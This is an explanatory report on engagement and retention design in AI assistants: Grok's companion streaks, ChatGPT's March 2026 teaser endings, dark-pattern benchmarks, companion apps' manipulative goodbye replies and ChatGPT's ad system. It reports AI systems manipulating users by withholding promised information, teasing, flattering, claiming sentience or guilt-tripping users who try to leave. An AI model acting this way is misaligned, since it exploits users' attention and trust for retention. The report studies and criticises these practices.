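Ani's score runs from −10 to +15 across five levels, and the highest unlocks exclusive responses and animations, according to CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*. Other sources confirm that the levels exist, but the exact numbers are less certain because they come from a software company's blog. Social Media Today reported that users had to reach a certain level before a character would engage in sexual conversation. In January, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, also found "streaks" that unlocked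 special clothing and push notifications that continued sexual scenarios.

Levels should lead users to talk to a character more, because they make progress by talking. Streaks, which typically count consecutive days of use, should lead users to return on more days each week. Both could also help xAI keep subscribers, since someone who has spent weeks raising Ani's score cannot transfer that score to a rival app.

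Users get company, entertainment and a sense of progress, much as they do from a video game, but a game usually doesn't present its next level as growing affection for the player. Common Sense Media judged that the levels and streaks create dependency, and found that even companions meant for teenagers became less safe in long conversations. xAI built rewards for continued use into the product, though we can't tell from the features alone how many users become dependent.

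404 Media reported that Grok's website exposed the prompts behind Ani and other personas. xAI could probably make Ani clingier, or more willing to let a conversation end, by rewriting a few lines of the persona's prompt.

### Features that work the other way

In August 2025, OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions and, in the same statement, rejected time spent as a goal. A reminder that people dismiss without thinking would barely reduce usage. To measure the effect, OpenAI could hide the reminder in a random share of long sessions, then compare how soon people stop and how much they use ChatGPT over the next week. The second comparison matters because someone who stops at night may resume the next morning. The trial of warning banners by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues is only a rough guide because it measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

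Stronger limits mostly apply to teenagers. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's have been able to set quiet hours during which ChatGPT does not work. Parents have to turn these on, and the teenager has to accept the link. Meta (2026) went further in an August 2026 agreement with US attorneys general. The agreement covers its social apps and includes default blocks at night and daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off.

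Some companies have barred teenagers from using companion characters. Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, announced a ban on teenagers in autumn 2025. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its characters until a new version was ready, according to The Siasat Daily's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. Meta was about to stand trial over its apps' effects on children, so the decision may reflect legal pressure as much as a change of view. Both companies lose some usage through these restrictions, at least from teenagers who give their real age.

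Some less intrusive defaults apply to adults. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks notify users only when there is something worth reporting, and may pause if the user stops paying attention. In August 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT check whether the user was still there during background voice conversations and end the session if no one answered. This saves the company money and the user's battery. OpenAI also reduced unnecessary follow-up questions in GPT-5.5 Instant, although Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* noted that the update's greater use of personal context could increase reliance.

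On August 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that people on its Free and Go plans would get unlimited text chats from the following week, subject to safeguards against abuse. Both plans carry ads, so extra messages can bring in revenue. OpenAI was also moving those users to a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which may have made the limits unnecessary if it is cheaper to run. The old limits existed to control costs, but they also interrupted very long chats.

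### Telling service from retention design

Four questions help separate features that serve users from features designed mainly to bring them back. Grok's streaks are a clear case of the second kind, and Pulse is a disputed case.

| Question | Grok's streaks | ChatGPT Pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Does it end when the task is done? | No, there is no task to finish | Each day's cards ran out, but new ones came every morning |
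| Is it off by default? | Companions were off at launch | Apparently on for Pro users with memory enabled; email and calendar access was off |
| Would an informed user choose it? | Some would choose the companion, probably fewer the streak | Probably, if they could choose the topics |
| Does the company measure success by task or by return? | Unknown | OpenAI cited both usefulness and engagement |

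Grok's streaks do well only on the question of defaults, because users must first turn on a companion. Even this is only partly reassuring, since agreeing to talk to a companion is different from agreeing to lose a reward for missing a day. xAI could find out whether users want streaks by offering the same clothes without one and seeing how many people still chose to have a streak.

Choices that people make before a company sets a default are better evidence of what they want than defaults they leave unchanged afterward. In September 2026 OpenAI let ChatGPT use newly connected health data without asking each time, unless the user had chosen a stricter setting. It said that more than 70 percent of health users had already chosen to allow this. That is good evidence of what the majority want, but up to 30 percent had not made that choice, and future users who prefer to be asked will have to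 find the stricter setting.

For some tools, repeated use is a fair sign of usefulness. Since August 2026, OpenAI has ranked ChatGPT's plugins partly by whether people keep using them after installation. Someone who keeps using a calendar plugin probably finds that it works, but it is harder to conclude that about someone who keeps returning to an AI companion.

Pulse was closer to a service than to a streak. It did some useful research, stopped after a handful of cards and let people choose their topics. Its disappearing cards and previews of the next day were retention devices, and OpenAI could have removed them without making the research worse. A scheduled briefing does better on the test because the user asks for it. Dots are harder to classify because they work toward a goal the user sets but can also text with whatever "may be relevant." A dot would pass the first question if it stopped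 texting once the goal was met, but not otherwise.

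## Replies written to prolong the conversation

Streaks and morning briefings get people to reopen an app. An assistant can also keep users in a conversation by the way it ends its replies. A reply may end with a useful offer, a question the assistant needs answered, or engagement bait, which is wording that withholds or teases something so that the user sends another message.

### ChatGPT's teasers in March 2026

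OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, and released GPT-5.4 Thinking on March 5. By March 7, Reddit users were comparing replies in which ChatGPT answered the question and then hinted at something better, according to MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*. When one user asked about wolf cuts, a shaggy hairstyle, ChatGPT ended its reply by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" that could ruin the result, but did not name the mistake. Some users complained that they never got the promised information when they asked for it, or that it didn't exist. Within two days, people had posted several guides to making ChatGPT stop.

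On March 16, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing," such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". The note confirms that the model used teasers, but doesn't give their frequency or cause. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment.

OpenAI had a plausible commercial motive for teasers. It had started testing ads in February, and MediaCat UK pointed out that better retention would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers. The publication cited figures suggesting that 80 percent of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day. MediaCat UK also suggested that teasers might have spread without being planned, if people in tests sent more follow-up questions after seeing one. Training on predicted follow-up messages, which Meta decided against for its characters, could easily reward teasers too.

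The cliffhangers may also have been an innocent mistake. OpenAI had said that its March 3 update would reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and improve the flow of conversation. An attempt to stop replies from ending abruptly could have gone too far, though OpenAI has not said that this happened.

### Testing the models outside ChatGPT

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for the cause by testing models without a system prompt. Its author was about to join the AI evaluation group Apollo Research but wrote in a personal capacity. The first test repeated the question "How can I rake my yard?", which often drew bait in ChatGPT, and found none in 450 replies from GPT-5 models. The second test put a sample of general requests to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found no bait in 864 replies.

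The author also tried the raking question on the ChatGPT website. The reply included bait on March 16 but not on March 17. Judging by complaints on Twitter, several models had started teasing users at about the same time, and all of them now seemed to have stopped. A change to ChatGPT's system prompts would explain this, because OpenAI can edit the instructions for several models on the same day. Several models are unlikely to have learned the same habit in separate training runs and then lost it at the same time.

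The first test is strong evidence about the raking question. If the models had produced bait in 0.7 percent of replies, the chance of getting 450 clean ones in a row would have been about one in 20. The second test is weaker than its total of 864 replies suggests, because only 126 came from GPT-5.3, the model named in OpenAI's note. A bait rate of up to about 2.4 percent for that model would still be compatible with the result. The other OpenAI models in that test were the small "mini" and "nano" versions of GPT-5.4. The count of zero also depends on the author's judgment, because the grading model flagged three replies as bait and the author overruled it.

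A bigger problem is the definition of bait. The author counted offers of extra work separately, and the bare models made plenty of them:

| Model, without a system prompt | Replies that offered extra work |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 19.0% |
| Three Claude models | 16–18% |
| Two Gemini models | 6–7% |

OpenAI's examples of teaser-style phrasing include "If you want…", which is a natural way to begin an offer. Some of what OpenAI set out to reduce may therefore have been present in the models even without ChatGPT's system prompt, and the prompt may only have made it more sensational. The author accepts that training could have left the models prone to writing bait, which a prompt then brought out.

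The timing doesn't show which explanation is right either. The author calls the account of when the teasers began "pretty speculative," since it relies on when people started tweeting. In its note, OpenAI mentions only one model and doesn't say whether it changed the prompt or the model itself. A quick disappearance fits both explanations, because in April 2025 OpenAI needed only about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one.

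The most direct test would be to run the same model with ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the fix. If only the old prompt produced teasers, the prompt would be the trigger. Without that comparison, the system prompt is the best guess. Even if the prompt was the trigger, the motive would still be unknown, since someone could have written the instruction to increase engagement or just to make ChatGPT sound friendlier.

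The episode also exposes a general problem with testing AI models. Researchers usually send a question straight to the model, while ChatGPT adds OpenAI's instructions and sometimes memories of earlier chats to a user's question. A model can therefore get a perfect score in the researchers' test while the product built on it uses teasers to keep users chatting.

### What the benchmarks measure

Two public benchmarks try to measure this kind of behavior more systematically. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into doing things they didn't intend. The researchers wrote sample prompts meant to provoke each pattern and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o judged the replies.

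The benchmark has six categories:

- brand bias, or favoring the developer's own products;
- user retention;
- sycophancy;
- anthropomorphization, or posing as a person;
- harmful generation, such as help with a crime;
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it.

The user retention category covers attempts to build a false friendship with the user, not teasers. The judges found such attempts in 77 percent of the relevant conversations on average, with rates from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B. Sycophancy was the rarest pattern, at 13 percent.

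These figures come from prompts designed to elicit problematic replies, so they are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. They are also poor evidence of a company's motives, since Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 93 percent on user retention, while GPT-4o, which ran in a very popular consumer product, scored 84 percent. All 14 models are now old, and Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically test the private system prompts in commercial chatbots.

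*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, comes closer to the March episode. It tests nine requirements from the paper's design code for chatbots, which draws on listening sessions with psychologists and discussions with safety staff at AI companies. Four concern posing as human: humanlike speech, words such as "we" that imply the model is human, failing to disclose that it is an AI, and inventing a personal life. Four more cover claims to have emotions, deference to users who are wrong, flattery, and presenting the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships. The ninth forbids "engagement hooks" such as cliffhangers. The term covers attempts to keep a chat going, bring the user back later or make them emotionally dependent when their request didn't call for it.

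The researchers started with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They selected 322 opening messages that had led to violations and added 647 that language models had rewritten to be more provocative while still sounding natural. Each message comes with a list of the requirements it is likely to test, for a total of 3,147 checks. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether each of 26 models failed each check. They also scored the same replies with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to see whether the choice of judge mattered.

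| Model tested | Failures, judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 67.9% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.6% | 34.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.5% | 26.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.5% | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.1% | 44.9% | 30.1% |

The judges ranked the models very similarly but disagreed about how often the models failed. Grok went from the worst score to the best in 19 months. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the test messages were public, so their developers could have trained on those messages. But the two models also had the lowest failure rates on a set of longer conversations that the researchers had kept private. These scores don't show commercial pressure making models steadily more manipulative.

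However, Huang and colleagues sent each message without a system prompt. Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of engagement hooks of any model, yet in January xAI's Grok app still had companions with affection levels and streaks. The benchmark does not test the system prompts that give those characters their personalities or the rewards built around them. It would probably also have missed ChatGPT's teasers if a system prompt caused them.

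Its results for hooks are among its least reliable, so a small difference between two models on this measure means very little. Claude Opus 4.6 found a hook in 49.3 percent of the replies it checked for one, while GPT-5.4 found one in 79.3 percent of the same replies. When the researchers reworded test messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest rate for any requirement.

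Both figures are also far above the zero in the LessWrong test, although neither test used a system prompt. The LessWrong author looked for clickbait in replies to general requests, while Huang's team counted a much wider range of behavior and chose casual and personal messages that had already provoked violations in other models. Neither number measures how often ordinary users encounter bait.

Engagement hooks may also be more common later in a conversation. The researchers found 229 real ChatGPT conversations in which the first reply broke no requirements but a later one did. Hooks made up 126 of the 273 violations they confirmed in this set. A benchmark that scores only the first reply would miss all of these violations.

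### When users say goodbye

The clearest evidence that the wording of a reply can keep people talking comes from companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the emotional tactics these apps use when someone tries to leave. In one experiment, each of several manipulative replies to a goodbye produced more engagement than a control reply on all three measures, including the time people spent in the chat afterward.

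Curiosity and anger explained why people continued the conversation, but enjoyment did not. Replies that played on fear of missing out worked mainly by making people curious, and ChatGPT's hint about the stylists' mistake appeals to the same impulse. Anger seemed to produce a short burst of messages without keeping people in the chat longer.

Some of the extra messages were protests. One participant wrote "Sorry that's a little creepy," and another wrote "You can't stop me." Other participants replied politely, perhaps because leaving without a reply felt rude. A company that counted messages would record all of these as higher engagement.

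Someone using a general assistant for a tax form probably feels less obliged to say goodbye, so appeals to guilt should work less well. Fear of missing out relies on curiosity, which doesn't depend on a relationship with the assistant, so that result is the easiest to apply to ChatGPT.

### What came before the longest conversations

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs, some through the Human Line Project, from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to label each message for 28 features, such as delusional thinking or a chatbot's claim to be sentient.

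The researchers then tested whether each feature predicted how much longer a conversation went on. In simplified form, their model was:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × feature + c × position in the conversation

Here "feature" is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If b is 0.69, the conversation continues for twice as long, because e^0.69 is about 2. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average. After a chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, they lasted over 50 percent longer.

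The longer conversations that follow romantic messages don't show that those messages made people stay. Suppose someone has one romantic conversation of 1,000 messages and ten chats about cooking of 10 messages each. On average, a romantic message will have about 500 messages after it and a cooking message about five, even if this person was lonely that night and would have talked just as long about anything. Users also often raised romance themselves, and the chatbot became much more likely to express romantic interest after they did.

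In their conclusion, Moore and colleagues write that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, which is a stronger claim than their data support. In their abstract, they write more cautiously that these topics could either cause heavy use or result from it. The 19 people were also selected because they had been harmed, so researchers can't tell from the logs how often such messages lead to harm. For that, they would need logs from people who had equally romantic conversations and were not harmed.

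A chatbot can give a user a reason to keep talking without ending its message on a cliffhanger. In the logs, one chatbot told a user, "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul." A search for teaser phrases would miss messages like this.

### When a follow-up question is good care

Questions also prolong a conversation, but sometimes an assistant should ask more of them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1 and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. It sorts users' messages by the kind of vulnerability they express, such as distress or a request for help, and the chatbots' replies by type, such as advice, validation or follow-up questions. It then estimates how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message.

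Chu's team had data from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. Over that time, the model asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within the user, it also increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere instead of challenging what they said. The team regards these changes as a decline, because questions and pushback can stop a chatbot from going along with someone's distorted view of their situation.

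Replika consistently asked questions and offered warmth. In replies to people with internal distress, its share of follow-up questions was 22 percentage points higher than Character.AI's. The 13-point gap between Replika and GPT-4.1 could have been due to chance. The comparison between products is also rough, because users of the companion apps chose which conversations to donate, while GPT-4.1's conversations came from a controlled study. The researchers did not test whether the questions made anyone feel better.

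Fewer questions from an assistant can be good or bad, depending on what the user needs. OpenAI advertised fewer unnecessary follow-up questions as an improvement in GPT-5.5 Instant, while Chu and colleagues treat a fall in questions to distressed users as a warning sign. Both can be right, because someone who wants to know how to rake a yard rarely needs follow-up questions, but someone who writes that they can't cope may need several before any advice would make sense. Replika's questions could be good care, a way to keep people chatting, or both, and we can't tell which by counting them.

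### Telling an offer from bait

It helps to look at what the user would lose by stopping. These invented endings could all follow an answer about raking leaves:

| Ending | If the user stops there | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the grass wet? If so, wait a day before raking." | They already have the advice they need | Useful question |
| "I can also suggest ways to compost the leaves." | They have a full answer and know what they turned down | Useful offer |
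| "Most people make one mistake that kills the lawn. Want to know what it is?" | They may kill the lawn | Bait |

An assistant that offers to reveal a mistake in its next reply has either withheld something serious that belonged in the first answer or used a trivial or made-up mistake to mislead the user into sending another message. A tester can't tell which from the wording alone, so they should accept the offer and read the next reply. Some ChatGPT users had already done this when they asked for a tip they had been promised and got nothing.

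Offers of extra work can become a nuisance, even when they are useful. GPT-5.4 mini made one in 70.6 percent of its replies, which looks more like a habit than a judgment about what each person needed. A good assistant would make an offer only when there was an obvious next step, and would accept a refusal. Repeating an offer after the user has said no or goodbye is a bad sign, however helpful the offer is.

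People seem to find this distinction easier than automated judges do. In a small check by Huang and colleagues, two human annotators agreed in 19 of 20 cases on whether a reply contained an engagement hook. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the humans 82.5 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 57.5 percent, not much better than chance. For now, a few hundred replies read by people would be better evidence of engagement hooks than many thousands scored by a single model.

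## The record of advertising in assistants

ChatGPT's teasers appeared less than a month after its first ads. Advertising could change an assistant more directly if a company let paying businesses influence the assistant's answers. Before showing its first ad, OpenAI promised not to allow this, and it made several other commitments at about the same time.

### From "last resort" to 89 countries

In May 2024 Altman called ads "a last resort" for OpenAI, according to WindPress' *AI enters the auction* (2026). Twenty months later, on January 16, 2026, the company announced that it would test them in the United States. They would appear on the free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month plan that reached the US the same day, as Willison (2026) noted in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. The announcement came with five principles, which Storyboard18 lists as mission alignment,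 answer independence, conversation privacy, user choice and control, and long-term value. OpenAI also said that it put "user trust and user experience over revenue," according to The Digital Voice's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?*

OpenAI's ad test began on February 9 with logged-in adults. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) described a sponsored link with small graphics at the bottom of the chat and thought it looked "harmless enough."

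At first, advertisers paid for every thousand times an ad appeared in ChatGPT. On May 5, OpenAI let them pay per click instead and began opening a self-service Ads Manager, which it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Small businesses could now buy ads without going through its sales team. On August 18, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that 31 European countries would get ads the following week.

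On August 31, OpenAI reported annualized ad revenue of $1 billion, a rate of about $83 million a month, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The annualized figure was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday.

In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people chat with an advertiser's own assistant. On October 5 it announced larger visual ads (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21 more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, but its September figure of 63 plus the 26 new countries makes 89.

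In November, OpenAI signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places ads on many websites, to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. When space goes unsold, an extra message from a free user costs OpenAI money and may earn nothing. OpenAI therefore had less reason to prolong chats than its average ad income per message would suggest, though deals like these give it more reason to do so.

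The long-term pressure is greater. At the Cyber Monday rate, OpenAI was earning about $2.50 a year from ads for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, including subscribers who see no ads. Its 2030 projection of $100 billion from 2.75 billion weekly users is about $36 per user. Launching ads in new countries cannot produce that increase alone, so OpenAI would also have to show more ads, charge more for them, or get more people to click and buy.

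### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) and OpenAI's help page for advertisers, choosing an ad works roughly like this:

1. The system checks whether the account can receive ads. OpenAI excludes its more expensive plans and accounts that it believes belong to someone under 18.
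2. It checks whether the conversation is suitable. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.
3. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for ads that might match.
4. A language model trained for this job reads the chat and nominates candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that it interprets what the user wants over several turns.
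5. Filters check each candidate's relevance and likely engagement, apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, and remove duplicates.
6. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
7. A last check blocks ads that are inappropriate or arrive too late. A separate model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

Advertisers can supply "context hints," which describe the conversations where their product might be relevant, but a hint doesn't guarantee that an ad will appear in them. If the user allows personalization, the system also uses information from elsewhere in ChatGPT, which in February included past chats and reactions to earlier ads.

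OpenAI calls its auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price," but its help page gives no formula. In the usual version, each advertiser's score is its maximum bid multiplied by its relevance. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose someone asks how to fix a leaking tent, and three advertisers compete. The figures are invented, but the bids are in OpenAI's recommended starting range of $3 to $5.

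| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent retailer | $5.00 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| Outdoor chain | $4.00 | 0.6 | 2.40 |
| Repair-kit maker | $3.00 | 0.9 | 2.70 |

The repair-kit maker wins even though it bid the least. If the user clicks, it pays $2.67 (2.40 divided by 0.9). An auction based on bids alone would have shown the user an ad for a new tent.

A less relevant ad can still win the place if its bid is high enough. If the retailer raised its bid to $7, its score would be 2.80 and its ad would be shown, though it is less than half as relevant.

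Which ad wins also depends on what OpenAI counts as relevance. According to the help page, the system considers "expected relevance and outcomes," and outcomes can include clicks and purchases. If the retailer rewrote its ad to warn that old tents are dangerous, more people might click. If that raised the ad's relevance score from 0.4 to 0.7, the retailer would win with its original $5 bid, and the person with the leak would see a more alarming and less useful ad.

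OpenAI offers advertisers a pixel, a small piece of code that reports what visitors do on the advertiser's website, including what they buy. Advertisers can also send this information from their own servers through OpenAI's Conversions API. OpenAI can then show ads to people who seem likely to buy. By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns either paid per click or aimed for an outcome such as a sale. A sale is better evidence than a click that someone wanted the product, but the system can't distinguish a purchase the customer later regrets from any other unless the advertiser reports the return.

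### What happened to the commitments

The table compares OpenAI's early rules with those in force by autumn 2026. "Narrowed" means a commitment now protects users less, and "widened" means it protects them more.

| Commitment or rule in early 2026 | Position by autumn 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | Same promise, with separate models and code for ads | Untestable from OpenAI's statements alone |
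| Ads are labeled and separate from answers | Same promise, extended to images | Kept |
| Only Free and Go users see ads | Unchanged | Kept |
| Only logged-in adults see ads | US advertisers can reach logged-out users | Narrowed |
| No ads near health, mental health or politics | OpenAI also tries to avoid "emotionally vulnerable" contexts | Widened on paper |
| No ads after generating an image | Visual ads appear while ChatGPT makes an image | Narrowed |
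| The most relevant ad comes first | An auction weighs relevance against bids | Narrowed |
| Advertisers get only aggregate figures, such as views and clicks | Aggregate figures now include purchases | Kept, with more data |
| Advertisers don't get chats or personal details | Same promise, but advertisers' agents can collect contact details | Narrowed |
| Guardrails prevent narrow targeting | Advertisers can target places and custom audiences | Probably narrowed |
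| Users control personalization | Unchanged | Kept |
| User trust comes before revenue | Unchanged | Untestable |

Most of the narrowed rules were test conditions, and OpenAI had said it would add ad formats and ways to buy ads. The rule about plans could also change. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI promised to always offer an ad-free plan but left open the possibility of ads on other paid plans.

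By May, US advertisers could reach people who weren't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. This makes it harder to keep ads away from children, because OpenAI bases that exclusion on what it knows or predicts about an account.

The rule about ads and images changed more visibly. Early on, ChatGPT did not show ads after generating an image, according to the marketing agency White Peak Digital. When OpenAI introduced visual ads in October, it started with image generation. OpenAI says it labels these ads and keeps them separate from the user's picture (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads were live by November 10 (Schwartz, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads*, 2026).

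An ad during a wait interrupts less than one in the middle of an answer. But OpenAI can now earn money while people wait, which gives it a little less reason to make image generation faster.

#### What advertisers learn

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, not conversations, but an advertiser can still learn something about an individual. A furniture shop could run one ad for people expecting a baby and another for people moving house, and OpenAI lets it put a different tracking tag on each link. When someone clicks the first ad, the shop's website can record that this visitor was probably talking to ChatGPT about a baby. That inference may be wrong, since context hints are only a guide.

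Advertisers are also sending more information to OpenAI. Companies such as LiveRamp and Hightouch now help businesses send their sales data to ChatGPT Ads. Custom audiences may increase this data sharing, because advertisers on other platforms often build them from their own customer lists.

#### Conversations run by advertisers

Sponsored Agents are the biggest change to what a person may read inside ChatGPT. After clicking an ad, a user can start a labeled conversation with an agent sponsored by a business and follow a link to the business's website. OpenAI introduced the format on September 16 in *Reimagining advertising with AI* and tested it with selected US advertisers. The company calls these conversations "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers," according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026).

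Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format* (2026) describes settings that Juozas Kaziukenas found in Ads Manager before the announcement. OpenAI reads the advertiser's website and builds a profile of the business. The advertiser then adds instructions, a list of products, live data such as stock levels, and forms that collect contact details from potential customers. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* reports that the agent can also recommend products.

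The advertiser's instructions work much like a system prompt with a commercial aim. OpenAI can allow this without breaking its promise of answer independence, which covers only ChatGPT's own answers. A shopper who asks ChatGPT about mattresses and then asks a mattress company's agent gets two replies in the same app, under different rules. The label could be as weak as the warning banner that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested on a flattering chatbot, although shoppers may be more used to being skeptical of what a salesperson tells them.

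### How other companies differ

Two days before OpenAI's January announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). This did not rule out ads later. Google earns most of its income from ads, so it can afford to keep Gemini free of them for longer than a company without that income. It could also use its large ad business to sell ads in Gemini if its plans change.

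PPC Land (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft already earned billions from "AI-powered ad placements." That phrase could include ordinary search ads that AI helps to place, so the figure is weak evidence about ads in assistants.

Since 2025, Meta has been working to make its AI chats part of its ad business, though its agent Muse launched without ads. A company can profit from a conversation without showing ads in it by using what the person said to choose ads elsewhere. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tried advertising but has reportedly stopped.

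Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads, and it mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT in a series of Super Bowl commercials, SiliconANGLE reported. Asad Awan, one of OpenAI's ad leads, responded to such rivals on the company's podcast, arguing that it is easy for a company to say it doesn't need ads when it doesn't serve hundreds of millions of free users, according to Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

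Awan has a point, since Anthropic depends much more on business customers. But Anthropic is still giving up a source of income, and its pledge is easier to check than OpenAI's because anyone who sees an ad in Claude will know that Anthropic has broken it, while users might not notice a slightly biased answer in ChatGPT.

### Will the separation last?

Critics doubt that OpenAI can keep its answers independent as the ad business grows. Battelle compares the ad launch with Google's 25 years ago and Facebook's in 2012, and expects the simple link to become a system that will "make Instagram look tame." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that advertisers will settle for a labeled box when ChatGPT's strength is its personalized conversation. It also reports the argument that users can't tell whether OpenAI has adjusted an answer to favor a product, because they can't see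 how the company trained the model. Hitzig resigned over ads because of a similar distrust of the company's promises.

The critics were right about the direction of the ad formats, which went from a link below the chat to a conversation with the advertiser in seven months. But Awan had described conversational ads as the next stage on the day the test began, so this was OpenAI's plan and not a sign that it had lost control of its ad team. None of the changes to formats, targeting or pricing is evidence that ChatGPT's own answers have become biased, which only tests of those answers can show.

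The technical separation of ads from ChatGPT is OpenAI's strongest reply. According to Awan, ChatGPT has no access to the ad on the screen unless the user presses a button to share it, and its answer will reflect this if a user asks about the ad. The separation also prevents a fault in the ad system from delaying ChatGPT's answers, so OpenAI has a practical reason to keep it, apart from any principle.

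OpenAI also argues that it needs users' trust more than it needs ads. Awan described an internal ranking that puts user trust first, then value to users, then value to advertisers, and revenue last. He said that a good ad is still not okay if it is "creepy." For example, OpenAI would count an ad as a failure if it left a user wondering whether the app was listening through the microphone, even if the user was happy with the purchase it led to.

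The argument that having several sources of income protects users is reasonable while ads bring in a small share of revenue, but it weakens as ads become the largest source. Suppose biased answers would raise OpenAI's ad income by 10 percent. With ads at $3 billion out of $50 billion, the gain would be $300 million, and losing about 0.6 percent of its other income would offset it. If ads brought in $100 billion out of a hypothetical $200 billion, the gain would be $10 billion, and OpenAI would have to lose 10 percent of its other income to offset it.

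Both calculations depend on users noticing. In Awan's example, trust suffers because the user becomes suspicious. An answer that quietly favored one brand of mattress might not make users suspicious, and then a company that cared only about measured trust would have no reason to fix it.

On March 26, OpenAI reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. At the end of August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong." This is some evidence that the ads didn't drive people away. But OpenAI gave no figures and did not explain how it measured trust, and in March its ad business was only one-thirtieth of the size it reached after Cyber Monday. The low dismissal rate may also mean that people had learned to ignore the ads.

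Another defense is that ads fund access for people who can't pay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reports that Friar said at Davos in January that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay." Awan contrasted ads with a free version that cuts people off after five questions. The unlimited text chats that Free and Go users got in August fit this defense, and people who dislike ads can pay for Plus. These are good reasons to have ads, but they don't make the separation more likely to last, and people who can't afford Plus have the least protection if it fails.

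Advertisers have had less control over some changes to their ads than users might expect. In October OpenAI introduced a tool that can rewrite advertisers' headlines, resize their images and change their links, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* (Southern, 2026) reported that the tool was on by default by October 30, though advertisers could opt out. In Doctorow's account, a platform eventually mistreats its business customers too. This default is a very mild version of that, as it may well improve the ads, and OpenAI was still competing for advertisers' money.

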